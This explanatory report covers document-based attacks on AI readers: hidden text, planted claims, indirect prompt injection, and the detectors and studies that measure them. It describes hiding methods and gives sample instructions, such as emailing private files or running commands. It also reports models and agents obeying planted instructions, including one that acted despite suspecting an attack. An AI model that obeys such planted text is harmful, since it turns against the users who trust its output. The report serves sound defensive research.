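# Attacks that work only because a machine reads the document

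## How a document reaches a machine reader

People now give AI systems contracts, invoices, reports and job applications to summarise, answer questions about and sometimes act on. An AI system does not always receive what a person sees when opening the same file. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a budget spreadsheet whose total appears as $1,000 in Excel, while widely used conversion software passes 1,000,000 to the AI system. The cell stores 1,000,000, and a common formatting rule displays it in thousands. The conversion software extracts the stored number but not the rule.

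That file is valid, but Excel and the conversion software treat it differently, so a person and an AI system get different totals. Someone could also deliberately prepare such a file so that it looks harmless to the colleague who approves it but misleads the AI system that reads it next, or even contains instructions for it.

A *machine reader* is software that takes in a document and produces a summary, a judgement or an action from it. Today it is usually a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, together with the tools that supply its input. The *human view* is what a person sees on opening the file normally, with values as displayed and text in its obvious reading order. The *machine view* is the text or image that reaches the model.

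### Rendering and extraction

Rendering means drawing the page for a person. The software works out the position, shape and colour of each character, then displays or prints the result. Extraction means pulling out the text so that other software can use it. Most people rely on extraction without noticing, when they search a PDF, copy a paragraph into an email or have a screen reader read a page aloud.

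Liu and Ming (2026) explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that PDF separates displaying text from extracting it. A PDF page holds drawing commands and character codes. To display the page, a viewer looks up each code in the font and draws the shape it finds there. To extract the text, software looks up the same code in a separate table that maps codes to letters. If the table is missing, the software falls back on the names of the shapes or, failing that, on the raw code. Programs handle these fallbacks differently. The drawing commands also need not follow the order in which a person reads the page.

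A PDF can include a table that records which characters each shape on the page stands for. Many fonts draw "fi" as one joined shape, and a search for "final" would miss the word unless the file recorded that this shape stands for two letters. According to Liu and Ming, the PDF standard introduced the table to support search and accessibility for fonts with unusual codes. The standard does not require the extracted text to match what the page shows. Before anyone fed PDFs to language models, a mismatch usually caused a failed search or garbled text when pasted.

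Office files separate content from appearance in another way. A Word, Excel or PowerPoint file is a compressed bundle of parts, and a number can be stored in one part while the rule for displaying it is stored in another. This lets a spreadsheet calculate with an exact figure and display a rounded one. PowerPoint stores the text boxes on a slide with their coordinates but no reading order. Li compares formats by how far the stored content can differ from the display. Plain text can differ little, since the viewer shows the stored characters. Web pages and emails can differ more because their styling can hide or move text, and Office files can differ the most.

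### From upload to model

The *ingestion path* is the chain of software that turns a file into the machine view. It starts when a user attaches a document to a chat. Li cites survey figures showing that 40% of American workers who use AI chatbots on the job have used them to summarise information from documents. The application identifies the type of file and picks a route for it. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that the business version of ChatGPT sends Word and PowerPoint files to text extraction, spreadsheets usually to a program written in Python, and images to a model that can interpret pictures.

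On the text route, Li divides the extractor's work into three decisions:

- **Selection** settles which parts of the file to read. Speaker notes, footers and hidden rows may or may not count.
- **Interpretation** settles whether to apply display rules. The two budget totals come apart here.
- **Serialisation** turns a layout in two dimensions into a single run of text, so that four boxes on a slide become a sequence.

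The specification for Office files exceeds 5,000 pages. Extractors process these files differently from one another and from Word or Excel, so machines can read one valid document in several ways.

The text must then fit in the model's context window, the largest number of *tokens* it can take at once. Tokens are short chunks of text, often a word or a piece of one. OpenAI estimates that 128,000 tokens is roughly 200 pages. ChatGPT Enterprise places up to 110,000 tokens from uploaded documents directly in the window. If a single document is longer, the first 110,000 tokens go in and the rest goes only to a search index, from which software fetches passages that match the user's question. The model may therefore receive only the opening chapters of a very long report and a few retrieved passages.

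Finally, the application combines the document's text with the user's request and its own standing instructions, and sends all of it to the model. The user has the original file and the answer, but Liu and Ming point out that users do not ordinarily see the extracted text, so they usually cannot compare it with the file.

### Giving the model a picture of the page

The application can instead render each page as an image and pass it to a model that can interpret images. The model then receives roughly what a person would see, and text that the renderer doesn't draw can't reach it through the image.

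Reading pages as images takes longer than extracting their text. Li timed one popular extractor at 63 milliseconds per document, while a checking system that draws each document with two rendering programs and has a model read the images took about 12 seconds. Extracted text also keeps the structure of tables and is easy to index for search. Prices do not always reflect the extra processing that images need. Anthropic's *PDF support* estimates 1,500 to 3,000 tokens of text for a typical page and adds the cost of the page image, whereas Google's *Document understanding* counts a page as 258 tokens and does not charge for the text embedded in a PDF. OpenAI lets developers set the level of detail in page images, since using both text and images can raise the token count.

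The large vendors use a mix of the two methods that depends on the file type. The table draws on Google's page, OpenAI's *File inputs* and Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*.

| Service | PDF | Other documents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's interface for developers | Extracted text and page images | Text only; for spreadsheets, up to 1,000 rows per sheet and a summary that a model generates |
| Google's interface for developers | Page images and embedded text | Text only |
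| Anthropic's Claude app | Text and visual elements up to 100 pages; text only from 101 to 1,000 pages | Text only |

Even when a model receives both text and page images, the extracted text can include words that the page does not display, unless something filters them out. Length also affects the input, since the Claude app stops including page images when a report grows from 100 pages to 101. Liu and Ming observed a similar switch in one commercial web service, where text found only in the extracted version was absent from the model's input for shorter PDFs but present for longer ones.

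For this reason, a model's name is a poor guide to how it will interpret a file. Li and Liu and Ming studied different formats, and both found that the ingestion path accounted for most of the variation they measured.

### Agents and indirect prompt injection

A machine reader can also be an *agent*, a language model that developers have connected to tools, such as a file system, a web browser or an email account, and that works through a task in several steps with limited supervision. Many agents build the ingestion path as they go. When asked about a spreadsheet, a coding agent (one made for programming) typically writes and runs a short script to open the file. It may write a different script the next time, so two runs on the same file can produce different machine views.

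An attack can also do more harm when the model acts as an agent. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) ranks the uses of a model in criminal investigations by autonomy. From lowest to highest, these are translating an examiner's request into commands for existing software, summarising large files, interpreting their content, and planning and carrying out an analysis as an agent. The paper treats permissions separately from this ranking, which seems right, since permissions limit the damage. A model that can only read files can still be wrong, but one that can write files or reach the network can also change things on the examiner's computer or send data out of it.

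The user's request and the document's text both reach the model as language, and the model sometimes follows instructions in the document. Earlier work on prompt injection, in which someone types text that overrides the developer's instructions to the model, mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first academic account of the version in which the user is the victim. In this version, called *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker puts a planted instruction, meaning text intended for the model to obey, in material the model reads while doing someone else's task. The attacker needs no access to the application and only has to put the text somewhere the model is likely to read it, such as a web page, an email or a shared file.

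Greshake and colleagues tested such attacks on working products, including Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. Instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. They compare having such a system process untrusted text to running untrusted code, an analogy that fits best where the model can call other software.

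The budget spreadsheet, by contrast, contains no instruction, and the model that reports 1,000,000 is doing the task its user set. If someone had created the mismatch deliberately, the figure would be a *planted claim*, a false statement placed in the machine view for the model to treat as true.

### Three kinds of reader

Criminal investigation illustrates these distinctions well because the suspect has controlled the evidence. Any file on a seized laptop may be there to mislead whoever examines it. Breitinger and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reader in such a case. A *deterministic tool*, such as the program that extracts text from a disk, follows fixed rules. A *human* examiner interprets and judges. A *model* does some of both, but its function is not fixed as a tool's is, and it cannot be relied on to treat evidence as evidence, as an examiner would.

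These readers can get different content from the same file even when each opens it directly. An examiner looking at the page cannot see white text on a white background, but the extraction tool picks it up and the model receives it. If words are saved as a picture, the examiner can read them but a model that takes only text does not receive them. Differences also arise because the model reasons over what the tools have extracted, and the examiner may know parts of the case only through the model's summary.

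Breitinger and colleagues call the result a *perception gap*. Applied to a person and a machine reader, the term means that the two get different content from the same file. Whether a gap exists depends on each reader's tools and abilities as well as on the file. An examiner who reads the extracted text instead of the page will find the white words, and a model that can interpret images will read the picture.

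### Hidden keywords for search engines

Text meant only for machines is older than today's language models. In the 1990s, web publishers put words for search engines in parts of their pages that visitors never saw. A 1997 legal notice, *Hidden Use of Trademarks on Web Site May Infringe*, reports that a federal court in California granted a preliminary injunction against the operator of an adult website that had hidden Playboy's trademarks this way. The judge found that Playboy would probably win its infringement claim.

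By 2005 web spam was common enough that Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina classified its techniques in *Web Spam Taxonomy*. They separate boosting techniques, which raise a page's rank, from hiding techniques, which conceal the boosting from visitors. They also report that publishers had abused the keyword field in the page's code so heavily that search engines gave it little weight or ignored it.

Google (2007) had a rule for publishers against hidden text and irrelevant keywords. Its spam policy defines the abuse as placing content on a page solely to manipulate search engines, in a way that human visitors cannot easily view. Tabs and slideshows that hide some text until a visitor clicks do not break the policy. Text was never suspect merely because it was hidden, and the same is true of speaker notes and hidden rows in ordinary office files.

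A 2026 article in Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, distinguishes hidden instructions from the older trick of hidden keywords by what the machine does with the text. Hidden keywords affected where a page ranked. A hidden instruction can affect what a model concludes about a person or a company and, if the model is an agent, what it does next. The old defence also works less well against hidden instructions. Search engines could ignore the keyword field and lose little, but ignoring part of a document is harder for a machine reader whose task is to read all of it.

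## When an attack depends on the machine reader

A forged invoice that displays a false total can mislead both an accountant and a language model. The budget spreadsheet does not mislead an accountant who opens it in Excel and sees $1,000, but it can mislead a language model that relies on extraction software, which gets 1,000,000.

A *reader swap* tests whether an attack depends on the machine reader. The file and the task stay the same, but a person replaces the machine, opening the file in the normal way and having the same power to approve, pay or send. If the harm disappears, the attack depends on the machine reader. The spreadsheet attack passes this test, but the forged invoice does not, because an accountant would pay it too.

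The test must specify a harm, because the two views of a file often differ in ways that don't matter. Li counts a difference only if it would change a decision or a figure, for instance by getting a budget approved, and ignores one that only rewords a summary. Li expects the most risk where one person inspects the file and another acts on the model's output. Someone who compares the model's answer with the displayed file can notice the mismatch.

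The result also depends on who replaces the machine. A careful auditor will catch things that a tired clerk misses, so replacing the machine with a person often makes the harm less likely rather than impossible. Judging whether a machine reader adds risk overall means estimating its marginal risk, which requires a baseline.

### Comparing the two views

Liu and Ming give a formal version for PDFs. For a document D, let V(D) be the set of claims that a person can see on the page, and X(D) the set of claims in the extracted text. They require two properties:

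- **Soundness:** X(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
- **Completeness:** X(D) leaves out no claim in V(D) whose absence would change the result of the task.

A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting it would change which facts belong in the summary or the answer to the user's question. The same footnote can therefore be material to one request and irrelevant to another.

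The budget spreadsheet breaks both rules because the extracted text adds a total of 1,000,000 and omits the total of $1,000. A pump manual that Li prepared breaks only completeness. Its footer gives a maximum safe pressure of 80 psi, but some extractors read only the main body of a Word file, so the model's summary leaves out the limit, though every sentence in it may be true. A compliance report with a false security certification in hidden text breaks only soundness.

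Li's own definition compares everything that an Office application displays for a file f (H(f)) with all the text that the model receives (E(f)). Li calls any difference between them an *extraction divergence*. An attack exploits a divergence that changes the answer to the task. H(f) includes the reading order wherever the layout makes it clear, so the same words in a different order count as a difference. Liu and Ming's version can also cover this case, because reordered words can make a different claim.

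H(f) depends on the application, since Microsoft Office and LibreOffice may display the same file differently. It also covers only the default view, which for PowerPoint is the slide show. Speaker notes therefore count as hidden, even though anyone with the file can open them.

Neither soundness nor completeness guarantees safety. Liu and Ming apply both properties to the model's output as well as to the extracted text, which catches a summary that repeats a hidden claim. But if an agent follows an instruction in a document to email a file to a stranger, every claim in its report to the user could still be accurate. The reader swap identifies this attack because it compares harms.

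### Finding the cause

Two further swaps help show whether the harm comes from the ingestion path or from the model. They extend the published definitions and are not part of either paper.

In the *text swap*, a person does the task using only the text the model received. If the person makes the same mistake, the text was already misleading when it reached the model, and the fault lies in the ingestion path. In the *page swap*, the model works from what a person would see, either as an image of the page or as an accurate transcript. If the attack still causes harm, the model is a weak point.

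Li ran an experiment similar to the page swap, using three current models and four kinds of attack. For each model and question, only the text changed. When the text came from a common extractor, all three models gave the attacker's answer in all ten trials. When it came from a clean document that plainly stated the visible content, they gave the right answer every time. One model checked the inflated budget total against the individual items, but the sum matched because the extractor had left the items unscaled too. A person with only that text would probably have reached the same conclusion, though Li did not test people.

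Liu and Ming instead changed the file, removing the hidden mechanism from each test PDF while keeping the visible page and the request the same. In 1,260 runs across seven commercial services, no model produced the attacker's claim. This rules out that the models were making up the false claims on their own.

Google's Gemini 3 chat, the web service whose input was seen to change with a PDF's length, offers something like a page swap. Through the developer interface, Gemini 3 repeated false content from 12 of 25 kinds of mismatch in one-page PDFs. The web chat, which appeared to read shorter PDFs as images, repeated false content from none of them in PDFs of up to 80 pages and from 21 in PDFs of 120 pages.

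Page images are an imperfect control because a model can misread an image for reasons unrelated to an attack. Clean text, which Li's experiment used, avoids this problem.

An experiment by Breitinger and colleagues shows that the same attack can work for different reasons in different models. They put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a simulated suspect's disk, beside a plainly visible note that identified the animals as triceratopses and told the reader to disregard the earlier label. The forensic software passed every file to the model as text, so the model could read the note but not see the photographs. The model reported to the examiner that there were no pictures of rhinoceroses.

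The researchers then gave two models access to the images. One corrected its answer and pointed out that the note contradicted the photographs, but the attack still worked on the other. Lack of access to the images therefore explains only the first model's mistake. The demonstration was small and used models that run on a local computer, so it provides little evidence of how often either result would occur.

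The text swap and the page swap together have four possible results:

| Person with the machine's text | Model with the human view | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the mistake | Avoids it | The ingestion path, as with the budget spreadsheet |
| Avoids it | Makes the mistake | The model, as when it obeys a visible instruction that a person would ignore |
| Avoids it | Avoids it | The path and the model together, as when the path delivers a hidden instruction and the model obeys it |
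| Makes the mistake | Makes the mistake | Separate faults in the path and the model |

A hidden instruction in white text belongs in the third row because fixing either the path or the model would prevent the harm. A person who read the extracted text would find the sentence odd and carry on with the job, and a model that saw only the visible page would never receive the sentence. In the fourth row, fixing one leaves the other fault in place.

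### Planted claims and planted instructions

The text swap also distinguishes planted claims from planted instructions. A claim can mislead anyone who has the machine's text and no better evidence, but an instruction works only if the reader obeys it. A person doing the same job would normally see that whoever wrote an invoice has no authority to redirect the work.

Breitinger and colleagues make a similar distinction between *modification*, which misleads through the content of the evidence, and *injection*, which works through its effect on the reader. The label depends on the reader as well as the text. In their example, an examiner would treat a note that a file "has been verified irrelevant" as a claim to check, but a model may treat it as an order to skip the file. Grammar therefore doesn't reliably separate the two, since a plain statement can work as an instruction. They conclude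 that a defender cannot tell from the content alone which of the two it is, and so cannot tell which countermeasure applies.

The distinction between planted instructions and planted claims matters for detection because a detector that looks for instructions will miss a false budget total. It also matters when interpreting the evidence, because Li tested only planted claims, as did Liu and Ming. Liu and Ming note that the same mismatches could carry instructions, but they leave open whether models would follow them.

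Models seem to accept planted claims far more readily than they obey planted instructions. Li's attacks succeeded in 64% of trials across eight products. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers, and confirmed about 15,300 planted instructions. They then ran 5,200 trials on 13 models. The highest rate at which models followed such instructions was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. The two studies used different files, tasks and models, so the comparison is only rough.

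Khodayari and colleagues also found that how a web page is fed to a model affects how often the model follows the instructions in it. When the input kept the page's structure, models followed the instructions in only 0.2% to 1.1% of trials, apparently because the structure helped them distinguish the page's content from the user's request.

Planted claims do not always work either. Breitinger and colleagues cite a test of eight code-reviewing models in which comments claiming that the code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the models' verdicts. Those models could examine the code, while the models that read Li's budget had nothing to check the false total against.

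### Instructions in plain sight

An attack can depend on the machine reader even when it hides nothing from people. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) imagine a customer at a drive-through restaurant who orders a burger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash drawer. The worker hears every word and refuses. Schneier and Raghavan argue that a language model might comply because it lacks the worker's sense of what is normal in the job and who may give orders.

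If a document contains such a request in ordinary black type, the machine extracts the same text that a person sees, and the attack can still succeed. The attack belongs to the class under the reader swap, and the page swap suggests that the weakness is in the model.

*CHAI* (2025) describes a physical attack in which someone holds up a sign in front of a driving system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. The paper shows three cases with pedestrians crossing, and anyone on the street could have read the sign in each. The system correctly stopped in two of them. In the third it went ahead, although it had stopped for a sign with the same wording in one of the other cases.

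A model may also comply even when it suspects an attack. In another of Breitinger and colleagues' demonstrations, a visible note told the agent to contact a web address before reporting its findings. In its written reasoning, the agent considered whether the note was an attack, but it contacted the address anyway.

People also sometimes follow instructions they should ignore. Schneier and Raghavan describe a scammer who telephoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, posed as a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. The University of Oregon's *AI Countermeasures and Accessibility*, a guide for teachers, warns against putting joke instructions in assignments to catch students who use AI, because many neurodivergent students may take them literally. The person in the reader swap should therefore be someone who could realistically hold the job and who makes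 mistakes as often as such a person normally would.

Most instructions planted in web pages seem to be hidden from human readers. Khodayari and colleagues found about 70% of them in parts of the page that browsers do not display, and styling concealed many of the others. Not all of them were attacks. Roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, which may frustrate the user of an AI tool but serves the site's owner. Whether such an instruction counts as an attack depends on whether the reader swap measures harm to the user or to the owner.

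### Screen readers and pasted text

Some teachers hide text in assignments to detect the use of AI. Blind students may use a screen reader, which turns text into speech. According to the Oregon guide, screen readers do not announce colour or size by default, so a blind student hears the hidden text as part of the question. Students who change colours and fonts to make text easier to read may also see the hidden text.

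These students are a real example of the text swap, because they receive roughly what the machine receives and can make the same mistake. In the reader swap, the harm disappears if the replacement reader is sighted and uses the standard display, but it may remain if that reader is blind. "Normal view" therefore has to mean the normal view of a particular person. An attack that depends on a machine reader when aimed at one employee may also mislead a colleague who uses a screen reader.

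Exam questions also complicate the line between claims and instructions, because the text swap depends on whether the reader is entitled to expect instructions from the document. A blind recruiter who heard a hidden order to favour one applicant would have good reason to ignore it, but a student who hears an extra requirement in an exam question has good reason to follow it, since exam questions are supposed to give instructions. A teacher who recommended the trick told Newsweek that a student who noticed the hidden text might mistake it for part of the assignment.

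Text for screen readers can also be legitimate. WebAIM's *Invisible Content Just for Screen Reader Users* recommends it in the rare cases where something is clear from the page's appearance but may not be clear from its text. Soundness allows an accurate description of a chart, for example, because a sighted reader could get every claim in it from the chart. It doesn't allow a false description, which adds claims the reader couldn't get that way. The Oregon guide reports that some teachers write false descriptions on purpose, and blind students have no way to know.

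A screen reader also can't stand in for every machine reader. Indiana University's *Hidden content and web page accessibility* explains that some ways of hiding web content hide it from everyone, some hide it only on the screen, and one hides it only from people who use screen readers. An extractor that reads the page's code may collect all of it. A sighted visitor, a blind visitor and a model can therefore each receive different content from the same page.

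A person can pass hidden text to a machine by copying and pasting it. Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University in Mississippi, hid an irrelevant word in white type in an essay question. AfroTech, a news site, reports that 32 of the 35 students in two classes failed part of their midterm. Gibson said they had used AI to write their entire answers, and the word had turned up in the essays. One student's score changed on appeal after she explained how her device's dark mode had affected the display.

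A student who read the question on the page and wrote the essay unaided would not have used the word, so the trap depended on the machine reader even though a person pasted in the text. But the students had a chance to notice the word, which someone who uploads a file usually doesn't. Pasted text often loses its colour, so the word may have been readable in the chat window, and Gibson pointed out that it was readable in the finished essay. The models treated the word as something the essay should cover, though it was hardly a claim or an instruction.

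### Older programs

The reader swap applies to other software as well as AI. A script that adds up budget totals would also read 1,000,000 from the spreadsheet, while an accountant viewing it in Excel would still see $1,000. Search engines that read hidden keywords were machine readers in the same sense.

Security researchers knew of such mismatches long before people uploaded documents to chatbots. They use the term *parser differential* for cases where two programs interpret the same input differently. Li places extraction divergence in this family, along with an attack called *Trojan Source*. In that attack, the code a programmer sees differs from the code processed by the compiler, the software that turns source code into a working program. Liu and Ming point to *PDF Mirage*, a 2017 attack that used fonts to make a PDF's displayed text differ from the text that online services extracted.

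We can test whether the harm requires a language model by imagining an older program with fixed rules doing the same task. Many planted claims would still cause harm, but a planted instruction in ordinary language usually would not, because the program has no rule for obeying a sentence in an invoice. Attackers have long taken over such programs, but only by exploiting a software flaw or using a command the program was built to accept.

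### Text that people can read and models miss

Conversely, automated moderation can miss abusive text that most people recognise, as Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) showed in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*. A human moderator would probably have stopped the text, so the harm depends on the machine reader. In Liu and Ming's terms, this is a failure of completeness.

Unlike in the main class of attacks, the text here does not look harmless to a person, so anyone who reviewed it before publication could reject it. The missing pressure limit in Li's pump manual is also a failure of completeness, but human review would not help there. The reviewer would see the limit in the footer and approve the manual, partly for that reason.

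Li found that such omissions are common in the software that prepares Office files for models. At 19 places in a file, at least one of ten widely used extractors read text that a person would not see, and at 12 places at least one dropped text that a person would see.

Breitinger and colleagues call content *unreachable* when a reader cannot examine it, as with the rhinoceros photographs, and *hidden* when the reader processes it but cannot tell from that content alone that something is wrong. Checking hidden content against other evidence can expose the problem. Unreachable content requires a change to the tools so that the model receives the footer or the photograph, because even a better model cannot recover content it never receives.

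## Invisible text in documents and web pages

A file can contain text that is invisible on the page but that software can still extract. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tried this with an algebra quiz. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge. A second version looked the same when rendered, but its extractable text also contained a sixth problem, a quadratic equation whose solutions are 3 and 8.

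Howard gave each version to two AI assistants, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both solved only the problems on the page when given the ordinary quiz, but also correctly solved the sixth problem when given the altered one. A person working from the printed page would not have seen that problem. This was a small demonstration by one person, who ran each assistant once per version, so it doesn't show how often the same thing would happen.

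### What hides the text

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes ways of hiding text in PDFs and web pages. Khodayari and colleagues counted many of the same methods among the planted instructions they found on the web. Most of the methods fall into six groups, according to what hides the text.

| What hides the text | Principle | Planted instructions found on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | The text matches its background or is transparent | 2,397 by colour or contrast, 20 by transparency |
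| Size | The letters, or the box around them, are too small to notice | 1,358 by letter size, 851 by box size |
| Position | The text lies outside the visible area | 1,802 outside the window, 20 far off the page |
| Covering | Another object lies on top of the text | 1,860 covered, 29 moved behind other layers |
| Visibility settings | The file marks the text as not for display, or trims away the visible part | 281 switched off, 108 trimmed away |
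| Unrendered fields | The text is in a part of the file or web response that the viewer never draws | 10,779 |

The first five groups overlap because many instructions were hidden in several ways at once. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,703 instructions hidden by a page's styling, but the counts for the separate methods add up to more than three times that number. The count for colour may be too high because it includes any text with less contrast than web accessibility guidelines recommend, and many people can read text slightly below that level.

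Most of the instructions in unrendered fields were in *headers*, technical information that a web server sends with a page. Visitors never see headers, and a model receives them only if the application passes on the server's whole response.

Office files can contain hidden rows and sheets, speaker notes, and text boxes placed outside the slide. Photographs carry metadata such as where they were taken, but Breitinger and colleagues point out that a model receives this only if the software extracts it as text. Some characters have no visible shape, and they conceal a message through the text's encoding rather than the page's appearance.

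### Why extractors keep it

Most extractors do not render the page. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, explains that a web extractor collects the text in a page's code without applying the styling rules that would hide some of it.

Saxton tested this with a mock council web page about bin collections, which listed an annual subscription at £52. The page contained six instructions for AI assistants, five hidden and one in plain view. One was to say that the subscription was free. The others included running a command and emailing private files to an outside address.

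Four of the six instructions reached the model as ordinary text, looking no different from the collection days. One of the four was the visible note, so three of the five hidden instructions got through. The extractor dropped the other two because one was in a comment in the page's code and the other was in an image description, and it didn't count either as page text. Like the quiz, this was a small demonstration by one person, using one page and a set of agents running at home.

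Different software for loading the documents could have let through different hidden text. Li found that a popular extractor reads image descriptions in PowerPoint files. Nakibly and Babo (2026) report in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that most agents working on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, receive the raw text of each post, including comments that the site never displays. Murray found that ChatGPT could read some hidden text that a common PDF extractor skips.

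An extractor that discarded all invisible text would also lose text that people want. Many scanned documents store each page as a picture with the recognised words invisibly on top, so that people can search and copy the text. Without the invisible words, an extractor would find no text in such a file.

### Hidden text with ordinary uses

Li checked 2,229 public Office files and found hidden text in 7% of the Word documents, hidden sheets in 6% of the spreadsheets and speaker notes in 71% of the presentations. A detector that treated all such features as suspicious would flag most presentations.

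Nakibly and Babo found that hidden text on GitHub is rarely an attack. They examined 142.7 million posts, including bug reports, proposed code changes, and comments. After they filtered out markers that common software adds automatically, 4.9 million posts (3.4%) still contained hidden text. Most of it was notes to human editors, passages that someone had removed from display, and markers for software tools. Only 2,281 posts had hidden text meant for an AI system, and 43 of those were attacks, or about one in every 114,000 posts with hidden text.

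Two thirds of the 2,281 came from projects coordinating their own agents, for example by marking a task as taken so other agents would leave it alone. Nakibly and Babo call hidden text an attack only if it tries to make another party's agent act against that party. It is therefore an attack when an outsider tells a project's agent to skip a security check, but not when the project configures its own agent to skip a bug report.

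The person who posts hidden text may not have written it. Many projects give contributors a form with guidance in hidden comments, and GitHub copies the form into every new post, so the contributor seems to have hidden the text. Such forms accounted for 60% of the posts that remained after two rounds of automatic classification. After Nakibly and Babo removed them, 1,019 posts that the classifier had labeled "attack" remained. They checked each one by hand and confirmed that 32 were attacks.

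People also hide instructions for AI systems without meaning to harm the reader. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, the organisers of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, put invisible instructions in papers to catch reviewers who were using AI. Others hide instructions for their own advantage. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) describes a court filing in which the person who filed it hid a passage telling any AI model to side with them.

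Khodayari and colleagues suggest that invisibility could help detect planted instructions. The GitHub figures show that invisibility alone is not enough. It is stronger evidence when the text also reads like an instruction to a model, since an author who only wanted to discuss such instructions would have little reason to hide them.

### Detecting hidden instructions

Murray's tool, PhantomLint, looks for both signs. It first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble known instructions to a model. It then renders the part of the page where each passage should appear and reads the image with optical character recognition. If the suspicious words are missing from the image, PhantomLint reports them as hidden.

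Murray tested PhantomLint on 3,402 documents in three sets. The first set contained 26 PDFs and web pages made for the test, which together used nine ways of hiding text. PhantomLint detected the hidden instruction in all 26.

The second set was 3,257 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. PhantomLint flagged three of them, all wrongly, a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. In each case the character recognition had failed, twice on letters from outside the English alphabet and once on a passage deliberately set in very small type. The conference's organisers had reported finding hidden instructions in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed them before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

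The third set held 119 real documents that contained instructions to a model, mostly CVs and research papers. PhantomLint flagged at least part of all 113 hidden instructions and correctly ignored the six visible ones. But Murray had found most of these documents by searching the web for phrases known to occur in hidden instructions, and PhantomLint looks for similar phrases. An unusually worded instruction was therefore less likely to be in the test and less likely to be flagged. The result shows that PhantomLint can detect text hidden by the methods people use, but not that it would recognise every instruction they might write.

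Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) built a larger and more artificial test in *CrackedPDFs*. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, such as invoices, memos and course handouts, and hid an instruction in 9,774 of them. The harmless files include matched variants of the ones with instructions, so a detector can't succeed just by spotting traces of the software that made the files.

Their main detector combines information about a PDF's structure with its extracted text. They tested it on 2,919 files based on documents not used in its training. It missed 2 of the 973 hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless files. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1, was 0.960.

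Nearly all the false alarms seem to have come from the matched variants. The detector's accuracy on the hidden instructions and their matched variants alone was 95.9%, which implies that at least 77 of the 78 false alarms fell on the 973 variants. It wrongly flagged about 8% of those and almost none of the other harmless files. Its false-alarm rate in an office would depend on how many ordinary files resemble the matched variants, which the benchmark doesn't measure. For the same reason, its overall rate of 4% is not directly comparable with PhantomLint's 0.09%, which comes from real papers.

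The benchmark also shows that a detector can perform poorly when it receives only the extracted text. PromptGuard, Meta's filter for planted instructions, found 25% of them. Another text-only model got a perfect score, but Thienpreecha and Subramanian discounted it because the model had learned to recognise marker words that their software placed around each instruction. Models that used only structure also did poorly, with the better of the two reaching an F1 score of 0.651.

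The main detector also did badly on some kinds of attack that were not in its training data. When the instruction was an acrostic, the detector gave the file a higher risk score than its harmless counterpart in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not claim that their results apply to real-world PDFs.

PhantomLint would probably miss a planted claim, such as the false security certificate in Li's compliance report. It would probably also miss Howard's sixth problem, which reads like any other line of a quiz.

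### Reading, flagging and obeying

Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection*, an article for search marketers, says that "LLMs now ignore hidden prompt tricks". Its author had asked two assistants to summarise a page containing a hidden instruction, and neither followed it. But a model that doesn't follow an instruction may still have read it. There is different evidence on three separate questions: whether hidden text reaches the model, whether the model warns the user, and whether it follows the instruction.

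*Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, a report in another trade publication, Search Engine World, describes a June 2026 test that recorded all three. The testers made a web page about an imaginary pair of earbuds and hid an instruction in it to praise them. Server logs showed that nine of the twelve assistants fetched the page. Of these, Mistral added the praise to its answer, and Claude, Grok and Kimi warned the user about the hidden text, so these four had clearly read it. The other five neither obeyed nor mentioned the instruction. They may have read and disregarded it, or their software may have removed it first. The testers ran almost every assistant only once.

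Leading models seem to obey simple instructions of this kind less often than weaker ones. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) had models grade student essays and research papers in about 40,000 trials, most of them with an added instruction to award full marks. The instruction raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points for three leading models of the time, and by nearly 20 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. For one of the three, Gemini 3 Pro, scores rose by over 10 points in some of the tests on longer papers. The instructions were in plain text, so the study did not test whether hidden text reaches the model.

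In other tests, models followed invisible instructions much more often. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Peer Review* (Torrielli, 2025) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini did so 78% of the time when the instructions were in research papers. The two studies used different models, tasks and wording, so the difference in their results is not good evidence that models improved in the months between them.

The absence of a warning doesn't mean that a file contains no planted text, because models often resist a planted instruction without mentioning it. In the grading study, the leading models mentioned the instruction in only 1.4% of trials, even though they mostly resisted it. In the web experiments by Khodayari and colleagues, commercial models pointed out the instruction in 25.1% of trials and followed it in 0.6%.

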